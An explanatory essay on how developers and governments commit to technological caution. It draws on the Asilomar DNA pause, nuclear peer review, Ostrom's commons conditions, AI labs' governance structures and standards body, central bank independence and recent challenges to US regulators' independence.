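The people who build a technology often notice its dangers before any regulator does, as the engineers who made Challenger's boosters did. If they could restrain themselves, or one another, a country might develop technology carefully even if its inspectors were weak. Scientists, reactor operators and AI companies have tried this. Governments have also shared a single laboratory, which gives their scientists less reason to race each other.

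### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making recombinant DNA. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that would copy DNA from animal viruses in bacteria.

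About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research under precautions that matched the estimated danger. The riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous would stay off limits.

As far as anyone knows, researchers observed the pause. Complying was easy because it lasted seven months and did not affect most of biology. Few laboratories had the necessary enzymes and skills, and their leaders knew one another, so anyone who broke the pause would probably have been caught as soon as the results appeared. Most of these laboratories also depended on public grants. Britain's Medical Research Council told its scientists to comply, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the Asilomar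 recommendations into guidelines for everyone it funded. A researcher who ignored them might publish a few months early but could lose every future grant.

The NIH guidelines worked less well once there was money to be made. Genentech, founded in 1976, took no NIH grants, so the guidelines did not bind it. By 1978 it was racing university teams to make human insulin in bacteria. A Harvard team wanted to use the natural human gene, which required the strictest containment, so it had to borrow a laboratory at Porton Down, a British military site, where contamination ruined the experiment. Genentech and its partners built the gene from chemicals, which the guidelines treated much more leniently, and won the race. Another team, at the University of California, San Francisco, had used a DNA carrier before the NIH certified it. Companies mostly promised to follow the guidelines voluntarily, partly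 because Congress was considering a law, but they also asked for exemptions to grow bacteria in larger volumes.

The Asilomar conference did not restrain military work, and its organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended, but at about the same time their government was setting up Biopreparat, a secret network of institutes that tried to engineer more dangerous germs for weapons. Biopreparat's scientists had no independent funder who could withdraw their grants, and foreign colleagues did not know about their work.

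Nobody knows how much harm the pause prevented. Later experiments suggested that the bacteria were less dangerous than Berg's colleagues had feared, and the NIH began relaxing its rules within a few years. Asilomar does suggest that scientists can stop for a while when they lose little by stopping and their funders agree.

### Reactor operators who inspect each other

After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, American electricity companies feared that one careless owner could cause them all to lose their reactors. That December they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company with a reactor joined. Teams that include staff from other plants visit each site about every two years, watch people at work for roughly two weeks, and rate the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

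In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how the ratings influence managers. INPO keeps the ratings from the public but reveals them to the companies' chief executives at a private annual meeting. An executive with a badly rated plant therefore has to face colleagues whose own businesses the plant endangers. The companies also insure one another's plants through a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

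Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant's owner did little until March 1987, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then sent the owner's board a damning assessment, and the company's two most senior executives soon left.

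INPO and the regulator can both miss the same fault. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, leaking acid ate through the reactor's steel lid until only a thin inner lining, about a centimetre thick, held back the cooling water. Workers found the hole in March 2002, after years in which neither body had recognised the problem. The regulator's staff had wanted the reactor shut down for inspection by the end of 2001, but agreed to let it run until February 2002.

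Advisers to the IAEA point out a more general difficulty with peer review. Reviewers may keep part of their findings private so that plant staff will speak freely, but outsiders then can't tell whether the reviewers were too lenient, and may also see them as part of the industry.

INPO probably made American reactors safer, but its effect is hard to measure. Operators reported far fewer incidents in 2020 than in 1984, but by then the regulator had also tightened its rules and many reactors had changed owners. Every company joined INPO, so there are no American reactors outside it for comparison.

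### Ostrom's conditions and the AI race

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who share a resource that any of them could ruin, such as a fishery, pasture or irrigation canal. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she showed that some communities had managed such resources for centuries under their own rules, although economists had often assumed that only private ownership or state control could save them. She also identified eight conditions that the lasting arrangements tended to meet. For reactor operators, the shared resource is the public's willingness to let them operate.

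| Ostrom's condition | Reactor operators in INPO | Companies racing to build frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clear membership | Every American operator belongs | New and foreign developers can stay outside |
| Rules that suit local conditions and share costs fairly | Operators run similar plants | A pause costs the leader most |
| Members help make the rules | Company executives govern INPO | Possible, though small firms may be left out |
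| Reliable monitoring | Peers inspect each plant | Inspectors from rivals could see trade secrets |
| Penalties that start small and grow | Bad ratings, higher premiums, then the regulator | A small penalty may come too late to affect the race |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Regular meetings and staff exchanges | Possible |
| Government lets members organise | The regulator accepts INPO's role | Competition law may forbid some agreements |
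| Local bodies within larger ones | Plants, companies, INPO and a world association | No comparable worldwide body |

Ostrom's communities also expected to go on sharing the resource for a long time. Suppose each member gains B a year from the others' restraint. A cheat gains G once and then loses that benefit for good. If p is the chance each year that the arrangement will still matter a year later, following the rules pays when

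G < pB/(1 − p)

Cheating is worthwhile only if it brings in more than 19 years' worth of benefits when p = 0.95, but just over one year's worth is enough when p = 0.5. Reactor owners expect to run their plants for decades, while an AI company that thinks the race will soon be over has little future cooperation to lose. The prize for winning also makes G, the gain from cheating, much larger.

Competition for customers need not stop companies from cooperating on safety. In 1979 most members of the US Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) held local monopolies, so they lost nothing by telling each other about faults. INPO still survived after about half of US reactors were sold into competitive markets, perhaps because no electricity company can win the whole market by starting a reactor a month early.

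Another problem is that Ostrom's fishermen were protecting their own catch, and they could have managed it perfectly while polluting the water of a village downstream. INPO protects outsiders because an accident that harms them would also hurt its members. AI companies might cooperate well to prevent accidents that would embarrass them all, but neglect slower or less visible harms to the public.

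### The AI companies' own standards body

AI companies already cooperate a little on safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes the Frontier Model Forum, through which six large companies share some safety information, and a pilot in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Felstead suggests that rivals could also report near misses to each other, pool computing power for safety tests, or agree to pause if a model crossed a danger threshold. But American competition authorities might see a joint pause as an illegal agreement to restrict output. Even an unfounded fear of prosecution could deter companies, so Felstead wants Congress or the regulators to say what they allow.

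In July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed a body that would test the most powerful models before release. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which inspects the American stockbrokers who fund it. According to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, he wanted the government to oversee the new body, industry to pay for it, and independent experts to staff it. By late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* was reporting that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that they had originally wanted federal oversight.

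American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and a federal agency approves its rules. A voluntary AI body would lack much of what makes FINRA effective, because it could not make anyone join. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea, and Scripps News quotes the Speaker of the House as saying that the companies have no consensus on standards.

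Smaller firms have the opposite worry, that the body will have too much power. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the largest labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. A test that costs $10 million would be trivial for Google but could ruin a start-up. Senator Bernie Sanders wants binding international rules instead. According to RTTNews' *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google Discuss Joint AI Safety Standards* (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, says industry standards would add to mandatory federal safeguards, not replace them. INPO's history supports combining industry standards with government regulation, but its regulator already existed.

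### OpenAI's non-profit board

A company can also try to change what its owners want. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and added a profit-making subsidiary in 2019, because it needed far more money than donors would give. The non-profit's board controlled the subsidiary, and investors could earn only up to a fixed multiple of what they put in. The board had no duty to maximise profits, so in principle it could stop a dangerous project however much it was worth.

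On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes how Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff, many of whom held valuable equity, campaigned for his return. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

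OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it could not make the staff stay. Microsoft had influence without a board seat because it could offer the staff jobs and the computers to continue their work. The directors also explained their decision poorly, which made it harder for employees or the public to support them. The episode is a weak test of whether a non-profit board could stop an unsafe model, because the board never publicly said it had dismissed him over safety.

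OpenAI later argued that its unusual structure made it hard to raise the enormous sums AI development required. In December 2024 it proposed to end the non-profit's control and turn its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Former employees and other critics objected that this would give investors something OpenAI had promised to the public. OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, and in May 2025 it agreed to leave the non-profit in control.

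The restructuring took effect in October 2025 and removed the limits on investors' returns. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and the right to appoint and remove its directors, while Microsoft held about 27%. Public officials had preserved the non-profit's control after its own board had been willing to give it up. Delaware's attorney general also secured a condition that directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security. Critics pointed out that the foundation and the company had almost the same directors, who would have to overrule their own decisions for the foundation to check the company.

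### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* justifies the company's structure by externalities, arguing that customers and suppliers can negotiate with a company but members of the public who might suffer from its AI cannot. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but it considered this insufficient because the law allows directors to consider the public without making them answer to it. It created a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company and elect some of its directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the trustees must pursue a purpose instead of serving named beneficiaries.

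Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public set out who would control what. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the main classes of share, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes a class for employees.

| Holder | Power |
|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
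| Company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of votes on most other matters, including the remaining directors |
| Public shareholders | At most 49.9% of those votes |
| Employees other than the founders | Votes on certain limited matters |
| Partners such as Amazon and Google | Generally no vote |

The seven founders together own roughly a tenth of the company, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their shares. They will keep their voting power, because it belongs to a separate share with no economic value. A majority of the founders decides how to use that share, so four people can control most shareholder votes. If there is no majority, the share is voted the way public shareholders vote. The arrangement ends after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining, and Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that the final prospectus then allows another 450 days before the company takes back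 the share.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Anthropic calls its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warns investors that its decisions may hurt profits. A few months earlier, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reported a warning from Harvard Law School that investors could block the mission. Founder control makes it less likely that investors will do so, but the public now has to trust the founders.

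The trust's power is permanent unless someone amends it. In 2023 Anthropic expected most changes to come by agreement between the trustees and either the board or the other shareholders. But it let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent, because the design was experimental and might turn out badly. The required majority was to rise as the trust gained power. Shortly before the company filed its S-1, loops (2026) reported in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the charter contained no such override, and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement. After reading the filing, the blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The trust is therefore well protected against outside investors, but less protected against the insiders it is supposed to check.

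The trustees also have to use their power. In early October one of the four board seats the trust fills was vacant, leaving three directors it had chosen and three it had not. loops notes that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, so the trust did not have the majority it was entitled to. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains; it has to choose directors who will. Its four current trustees are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former head of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. thezvi thinks they look well suited to running a company properly but not to judging the dangers of AI.

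The trustees also do not decide on most releases. Sharma (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that the chief executive and another company official make the final decision on whether a model's risks are acceptable. The board and the trust must both approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. This is a useful check, because that argument keeps everyone racing in theoretical models of competition. But if the company broke the trust agreement, outside shareholders could sue to enforce it only after together holding at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year. At the $1.5 trillion valuation given in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), such a stake would cost roughly $100 billion, even excluding non-voting shares.

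Sharma suggests asking whether a company could afford a 90-day delay. Anthropic has committed to about $450 billion of cloud computing over seven to ten years. If payments are spread evenly, 90 days' worth would be $11–16 billion. In June it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, and it could keep selling its existing models during a delay. Anthropic could therefore pay for a pause, but its rivals might overtake it, because a trust can make one company more cautious without restraining the others. According to thezvi, Anthropic says it will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but that other measures to slow development must apply to the whole industry.

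### CERN's shared laboratory

Twelve European countries founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. None could easily afford the largest accelerators alone. Each member pays according to the size of its economy and has one vote on the governing council. The founding treaty rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results.

CERN handled its worst recent accident well. In September 2008, nine days after its Large Hadron Collider started up, a faulty electrical connection caused a leak of several tonnes of helium and damaged dozens of magnets. Nobody was hurt. CERN published the cause within weeks, took 14 months to restart the machine, and then ran it at about half its intended energy for two years. It did this even though Fermilab, near Chicago, was also searching for the Higgs boson.

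Some people had feared that CERN's collider would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Most of the physicists who reviewed the danger for CERN were its own staff, so the review wasn't independent, but they published their reasoning and outsiders could check it. Cosmic rays had already caused similar collisions on Earth many times without such a disaster. Courts in the United States and Europe refused to stop the machine.

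Member countries could easily accept this openness because discovering the Higgs boson gave nobody a weapon or a product. They lost nothing by sharing the data and had no reason to run a secret collider at home. When the World Wide Web, invented at CERN in 1989, turned out to be useful, the laboratory gave it away. Governments would probably behave differently if the main results could win a war or a trillion-dollar market, and this is the difficulty with proposals for a CERN for AI. They might keep their best scientists in a national laboratory instead of sending them to the shared one.

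CERN also depends on its members' governments, which wrote its treaty, fund it and can leave. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the council ended CERN's cooperation agreement with Russia in 2024, although CERN continued to work with an international institute based in Russia. CERN does no military research, but hundreds of scientists at Russian institutions lost access to it.

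## How a government can bind its successors to caution

Inspectors and courts can restrain developers only while governments let them. A reactor may run for sixty years, but a legislature can usually repeal a law as easily as an earlier one passed it. A government that wants caution to last therefore has to make promises that later governments will have reasons to break.

### Why governments break sensible promises

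A promise is time-inconsistent if it is worth making today but may not be worth keeping later. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrated the problem with houses on a flood plain. A government that doesn't want people to build there announces that it won't pay for dams. But once houses are there, protecting them is worth the cost. People foresee this, so they build, and the government then builds the dams. A law against building on the plain would have avoided the expense of both the houses and the dams.

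The problem in the example arises because people act early on what they expect the government to do later, not because anyone is foolish or corrupt. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that it can arise even in a society of identical households, so it doesn't require one group to exploit another.

To put this formally, let x₁ and x₂ be people's earlier and later decisions, π₂ the government's later policy, and S the welfare of society. By the time the government chooses π₂, people have already chosen x₁, so it leaves out this term:

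(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

The first factor is how much the expected policy changes people's earlier decisions, such as how many more houses they build because they expect a dam. The term in brackets is what society gains or loses from each extra house, both directly and through later decisions. Choosing the best policy at each moment gives the best overall result only if one of the two is zero.

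### A halt that nobody believes

Safety rules can fail for the same reason. Suppose a project is worth 10 to its developer and carries a 5% chance of a disaster that costs the public 100, an expected loss of 5. Spending 2 on a precaution at the design stage would cut the chance to 1% and the expected loss to 1. The developer bears none of the loss, so it prefers to save the money. The government announces that it will halt any project that lacks the precaution.

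| | Developer believes the halt | Developer doesn't believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the precaution | 2 | 0 |
| Developer's profit | 8 | 10 |
| Expected loss to the public | 1 | 5 |
| Net value to society | 7 | 5 |

If a developer believes the government will halt a project that lacks the precaution, it spends 2 on the precaution, because a halted project would earn nothing. If it doubts the threat, it skips the precaution, which can't be added once the project is finished. Halting the finished project would give society 0 and allowing it would give 5, so the government waives the halt, as the developer expected.

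The threat can work even if the developer is unsure the government will carry it out. If the developer thinks there is a chance q that the government will halt the project, skipping the precaution earns 10(1 − q) on average, which is less than 8 once q exceeds 20%. Institutions that only sometimes stop a careless project could therefore make many developers careful.

A government's threat to halt a carelessly developed project is easier to believe when the project is more dangerous. If the careless version had a 15% chance of disaster, the expected loss would be 15, and any sensible government would halt it. Credibility matters most for projects that seem worth having even when the developer has been careless. A government that badly wants a technology, perhaps for military reasons, will see many projects this way.

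A fine of 3 would also persuade the developer to spend 2, and the government would have less reason to waive it, because a fine transfers money without destroying the project. But the government would again be tempted to waive the fine if it would bankrupt a developer the government wants to keep. The soft budget constraint that protected Soviet factories is partly this problem, since a state that is unwilling to lose a factory can't credibly threaten it. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* gives bank regulation as one example, and governments have often promised not to rescue banks and then rescued them.

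### Giving the decision to someone else

One solution is to delegate the decision to an official who will want to carry out the halt. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed putting monetary policy in the hands of someone who dislikes inflation more than the public does. A safety regulator could similarly multiply public losses by a weight w greater than 1. In the example, the regulator halts the careless project if 5w is greater than 10, and allows the careful one if w is less than 8. Any regulator who counts losses at between two and eight times their value therefore gets the best result. One who counts them at nine times their value would block even the careful project, so the developer would have no reason to be careful.

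Delegation achieves little if the government can replace a regulator who orders an unwelcome halt. Legislatures therefore give regulators fixed terms and let the government dismiss them only for causes such as neglect of duty.

### Making a rule hard to repeal

Entrenchment makes a rule harder to repeal than it was to pass. In 1978 Austrians voted by a margin of about one percentage point not to open a nuclear plant they had already built at Zwentendorf, and parliament banned nuclear power. In 1999 parliament wrote the ban into the constitution, so repeal now needs a two-thirds majority. Germany, which relied on ordinary laws, adopted a nuclear phase-out in 2002, extended its reactors' lives in 2010, reversed that extension after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and closed its last reactor in 2023. The comparison may overstate the effect of entrenchment, because nuclear power has been so unpopular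 in Austria that an ordinary law would probably have survived too.

Rules also last longer if powerful groups profit from them. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed American reforms after Congress passed them. The 1986 tax reform removed many special exemptions, but no organised group gained from a simple tax code, and Congress soon began adding exemptions again. Airline deregulation lasted because Congress abolished the board that had set fares and routes, so airlines that wanted the old system back had nowhere to apply, and because new airlines had built their businesses on the new system.

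Safety rules can acquire defenders among the companies that have paid to comply with them. By 2018 American power companies had spent about $18 billion to meet limits on mercury pollution. When the government reconsidered the legal basis for the limits, the companies asked it to keep them. A company that has paid for a precaution does not want its rivals to escape the cost, so competition can help to preserve a rule. But established companies may defend a useless rule just as keenly if it keeps newcomers out.

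Finally, a rule can take effect automatically, so that nobody has to make an unpopular decision. The licence of an American reactor lists the safety equipment that must be working. If too much of it fails, the operators have to shut the reactor down within hours unless the regulator grants an exemption. A shutdown costs one company a few days' income, which is rarely enough to start a campaign for repeal. Automatic rules have fared worse where each use is very expensive. A 1985 law was supposed to cut US government spending whenever the deficit passed a yearly target. Congress relaxed the targets in 1987 and replaced the system in 1990, when it would have required enormous cuts.

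### What independent central banks have achieved

Central banks are the best-studied case of delegation. Kydland and Prescott assumed that unemployment, u, depends on how far inflation differs from what people expected:

u = u* + λ(e − i)

Here u* is the normal rate of unemployment, e is expected inflation, i is actual inflation, and λ is a positive constant. A government can reduce unemployment by letting inflation rise above expectations, so it is tempted to do this before an election. But people learn to expect it and raise wages and prices in advance. The country ends up with higher inflation and the same unemployment. A central bank that cares less about the next election can promise low inflation more convincingly.

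Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared sixteen rich countries. Those with politically controlled central banks tended to have higher and more variable inflation. Alesina and Summers found little evidence that political control affected growth, unemployment or real interest rates. Independence therefore seemed to keep inflation lower and steadier without visible economic harm, as the theory predicts.

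The comparison doesn't prove that independence caused the low inflation. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* warns that such studies may have found only the immediate cause. Germans, for example, remembered the ruinous inflation of the 1920s, so they might have insisted on stable prices even without an independent bank. Researchers also have to use judgement when they turn legal provisions into a score. Some samples mix periods of fixed and floating exchange rates, and a country that fixes its currency to the dollar gives up much of its control over inflation even if its central bank is independent.

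Many governments then made their central banks more independent, which allows comparisons over time. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Central Bank Independence and Inflation*, none of 72 central banks had strong independence in the 1980s, compared with 28 of 96 in 2003. Independence seems to explain more of the fall in inflation in poorer countries than in rich ones. The reforms appear to have worked best where politicians faced moderate constraints. There was less to correct where constraints were already strong, and politicians could ignore the new law where they were very weak.

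Politicians who lose one way of pleasing voters may also turn to another. Government spending tended to rise in countries where central bank reform had reduced inflation. Something similar may have happened in China, where companies with political connections paid fewer pollution fines after provinces made officials' promotion depend on limiting workplace deaths.

It is harder to tell when a safety regulator has become lax than when a central bank has. Anyone can check the inflation rate every month, so a central bank that breaks its promise is soon found out. A nuclear regulator could become too lenient and still go twenty years without an accident.

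### The attempt to dismiss a Federal Reserve governor

The governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, serve fourteen-year terms, and a president may dismiss them only "for cause". In August 2025 President Trump, who wanted lower interest rates, tried to dismiss Governor Lisa Cook. He alleged that she had made false statements on mortgage applications before joining the bank, which she denies. Trump was the first president to try to dismiss a sitting governor, according to The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed's Cook with fresh White House inquiry*.

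On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook could stay in office while she challenged her dismissal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the court upheld the governors' protection against removal without cause and said a president must give them notice and a hearing. It did not decide whether the allegations against Cook were sufficient cause. Trump then set up a committee of three officials from his own administration, whose closed hearing was scheduled for 14 December, according to National Law Review's *Trump Committee to Hold Hearing on Possible Removal of Lisa D. Cook*. The Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that Cook has refused to attend and that her lawyer called the panel a façade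 for a decision already made.

The Federal Reserve has continued to defy the president. In September it raised interest rates by a quarter of a percentage point under Kevin Warsh, the chairman Trump had chosen. Mint's *The midterms give Fed more room to raise rates* says Trump blamed the "very tough board" and not Warsh. Stephen Miran, another Trump appointee, had voted for easier policy at all six meetings he attended, but nobody joined him at five of them. In November the Democrats won control of the Senate, so they can now block Trump's nominees. Hindustan Times' *The Democratic surge will cap Trump's reach at the Fed* describes the earlier checks on the president as piecemeal.

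The legal protection depended on a court willing to enforce it, and one more vote against Cook might have ended it. The governors' long terms also mattered, since a president can normally replace only a few of them.

### How long institutions last

In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied constitutions written since 1789 and put their typical life at about 19 years. If half of all constitutions disappear every 19 years, the share that survives for 50 years is

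0.5^(50/19) = 0.5^2.63 ≈ 0.16

or about 16%. This corresponds to a 3.6% chance of replacement each year. For a 90% chance of lasting 50 years, the yearly risk would have to fall to about 0.2%. The constant rate is a simplification, because some countries are far more stable than others. Elkins and colleagues found a typical life of about 32 years in Western Europe, but only 10 to 12 in Africa and Latin America.

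These figures are only a rough guide to how long safety rules last, because a regulator may survive a change of constitution and a government may ignore a constitution without replacing it. Studies of government agencies are more relevant, but they disagree. Herbert Kaufman found in 1976 that 148 of the 175 American agencies that existed in 1923 still existed fifty years later. David Lewis (2002) found that 62% of agencies created after 1946 no longer existed by 1997. Kaufman started with agencies that had already survived their early years, which probably explains much of the difference. Lewis also found that agencies were most at risk when their political opponents came to power, so a regulator that only one party supports may not outlast that party's time in office.

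Elkins and colleagues also found that constitutions tended to last longer if they were easier to amend. Entrenching a rule can therefore shorten its life, because people who can't change a rule they dislike may get rid of the whole constitution.

### Three offices for future generations

Some parliaments have appointed an official to defend people not yet born. This addresses an extreme kind of externality, because future people can't vote, sue or buy from someone else.

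| | Israel | Hungary | Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law passed | 2001 | 2007 | 2015 |
| Main powers | Demand information, comment on bills and in practice delay them | Investigate complaints, demand an end to environmental damage, go to court | Advise and review public bodies, which must publish a response |
| What happened | No successor after 2006; abolished in 2010 | Merged into the general ombudsman's office in 2012, with reduced powers | Still operating under its second commissioner |

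The Israeli commissioner could slow legislation by asking for time to prepare an opinion. This annoyed members of parliament, who also complained about the cost, and they let the post lapse when the first five-year term ended. The Hungarian office had the strongest powers of the three. It lost its separate status under a government that had a two-thirds majority, wrote a new constitution, and weakened many other checks on itself.

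The Welsh commissioner can't block government decisions, which may be why the office has survived. Its advice still seems to have a little influence. The first commissioner opposed a new motorway near Newport, and the Welsh government dropped the plan in 2019, though it also cited the cost. Three cases are too few to show that strong powers get an office abolished sooner. But the pattern fits Patashnik's account, because politicians could abolish offices that annoyed them without facing objections from the future generations those offices served.

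### The American nuclear regulator since 2025

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is a current test of several of these protections. Under rules that Congress has not repealed, its five members serve staggered five-year terms, no more than three may belong to one party, and a president may dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct.

Trump's administration has nevertheless changed how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) works. Stein's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* describes a February 2025 order that required independent agencies to submit regulatory decisions to the White House before completing them. In June, Trump abruptly dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, whose term ran until 2029. An administration official working at the NRC reportedly expected it to "rubberstamp" reactor designs that the Department of Energy had already approved.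 Because that department promotes nuclear power, the practice would partly undo Congress's 1974 decision to separate promotion from regulation.

Executive Order 14300, which Trump signed in May 2025, requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to decide on new reactors within 18 months and on licence renewals within 12, according to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026). The order enforces these deadlines by limiting the fees the NRC can recover, so a slow review costs it money. The order also called for a complete revision of the NRC's rules, and the first results have appeared.

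In March 2026 the commission approved new rules for advanced reactors. Campbell's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes that the commission dropped a proposed requirement to keep the public's radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable". The NRC replied that its general radiation standards were sufficient. In November it published a rule that narrows the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that licence renewals will no longer go to the panel automatically. The panel will also lose its right to propose a new rule and get an answer within 90 days. The change takes effect in February 2027 unless serious objections arrive.

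The Supreme Court greatly weakened the commissioners' position on the day it protected Cook. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine justices overruled a 1935 precedent and held that a president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer and competition regulator, without cause. The majority argued that officials who use the president's power must answer to the president, who answers to the voters. Justice Sotomayor replied for the dissenters that Congress had long kept some functions at a distance from party politics, and her first example was nuclear energy.

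The ruling doesn't mention every agency, and it did not explicitly end federal energy commissioners' protection from dismissal, according to a Harvard lawyer interviewed for *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026). But the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of commissions at will. Scripps News' *Trump removes remaining members of the federal Election Assistance Commission* reports that Trump fired two election commissioners within days of the ruling, and that an official cited it as grounds.

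The court exempted the Federal Reserve because it resembles banks that Congress founded in the country's first decades, a precedent that no reactor regulator has. Investors also help protect the central bank's independence, because they can sell government bonds as soon as they think it is threatened, which raises the government's borrowing costs. No market reacts in the same way when a reactor regulator becomes more lenient.

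Congress could still require a minimum number of commissioners for a decision, or more than a bare majority. These rules encourage caution only when a developer needs permission, because a commission too divided to license a new reactor is also too divided to close a dangerous one. Justice Gorsuch, who sided with the majority, pointed out that Congress gave these agencies their powers by simple majorities but might now need two-thirds of both houses to take them back, since a president could veto the attempt.

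It is too early to say whether any of this has made reactors less safe. Even if the yearly risk of a major accident had risen to 1 in 1,000 per reactor, there would have been an 87% chance of no major accident at any of the country's 94 or so reactors in the 18 months since the May 2025 order.

Some evidence suggests that the NRC can still resist. It recently extended its review of a uranium enrichment plant until June 2027. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes a November rule that sets strict deadlines for licensing hearings, but says the commission dropped plans to limit representation by people who aren't lawyers. In October the NRC allowed applicants to reuse test results from the energy and defence departments. After critics objected, it added a statement that safety standards would not change, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor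 license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The legal duty to publish proposals and consider comments appears to have had some effect, even though the commissioners' jobs are not secure.

Stein argues that the NRC was never fully independent. Presidents have always chosen its members and approved its budget. After 2019, commissioners took an average of 270 days to vote on staff proposals, although their own procedures allowed 18 to 60. A government can reasonably object to such delays, and slow approval of clean power also does harm. The new chairman, Ho Nieh, says that independence doesn't mean isolation. However, Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that he defined success as "shovels in the ground", which is how a promoter of nuclear power would measure it.

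In the worked example, a developer takes the precaution if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that a halt would stand. The commission still has the legal power to refuse a licence, but a commissioner who votes to do so may now lose their job. Developers will probably lower their estimates of q, even if the commission never acts improperly.

### Keeping a decision but losing the judgement behind it

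A binding rule can make up for a successor's lack of determination to carry out a decision, but it can't replace good judgement about what to decide. Even a good rule is based on the dangers known when it was written, and a later danger may need a different rule.

A rule that binds later governments can stay in force after the science has changed, as an American food law shows. In 1958 Congress passed the Delaney clause, which banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. The rule was simple and automatic, as Kydland and Prescott would later recommend. In 1977 regulators proposed to ban the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder tumours in rats. After protests from dieters and diabetics, Congress went back on its commitment and suspended the ban. Scientists later concluded that the tumours arose in a way that doesn't apply to humans. In January 2025, 67 years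 after it was passed, the clause led regulators to ban a red food dye, although they said the dye caused cancer in rats by a process that does not occur in people.

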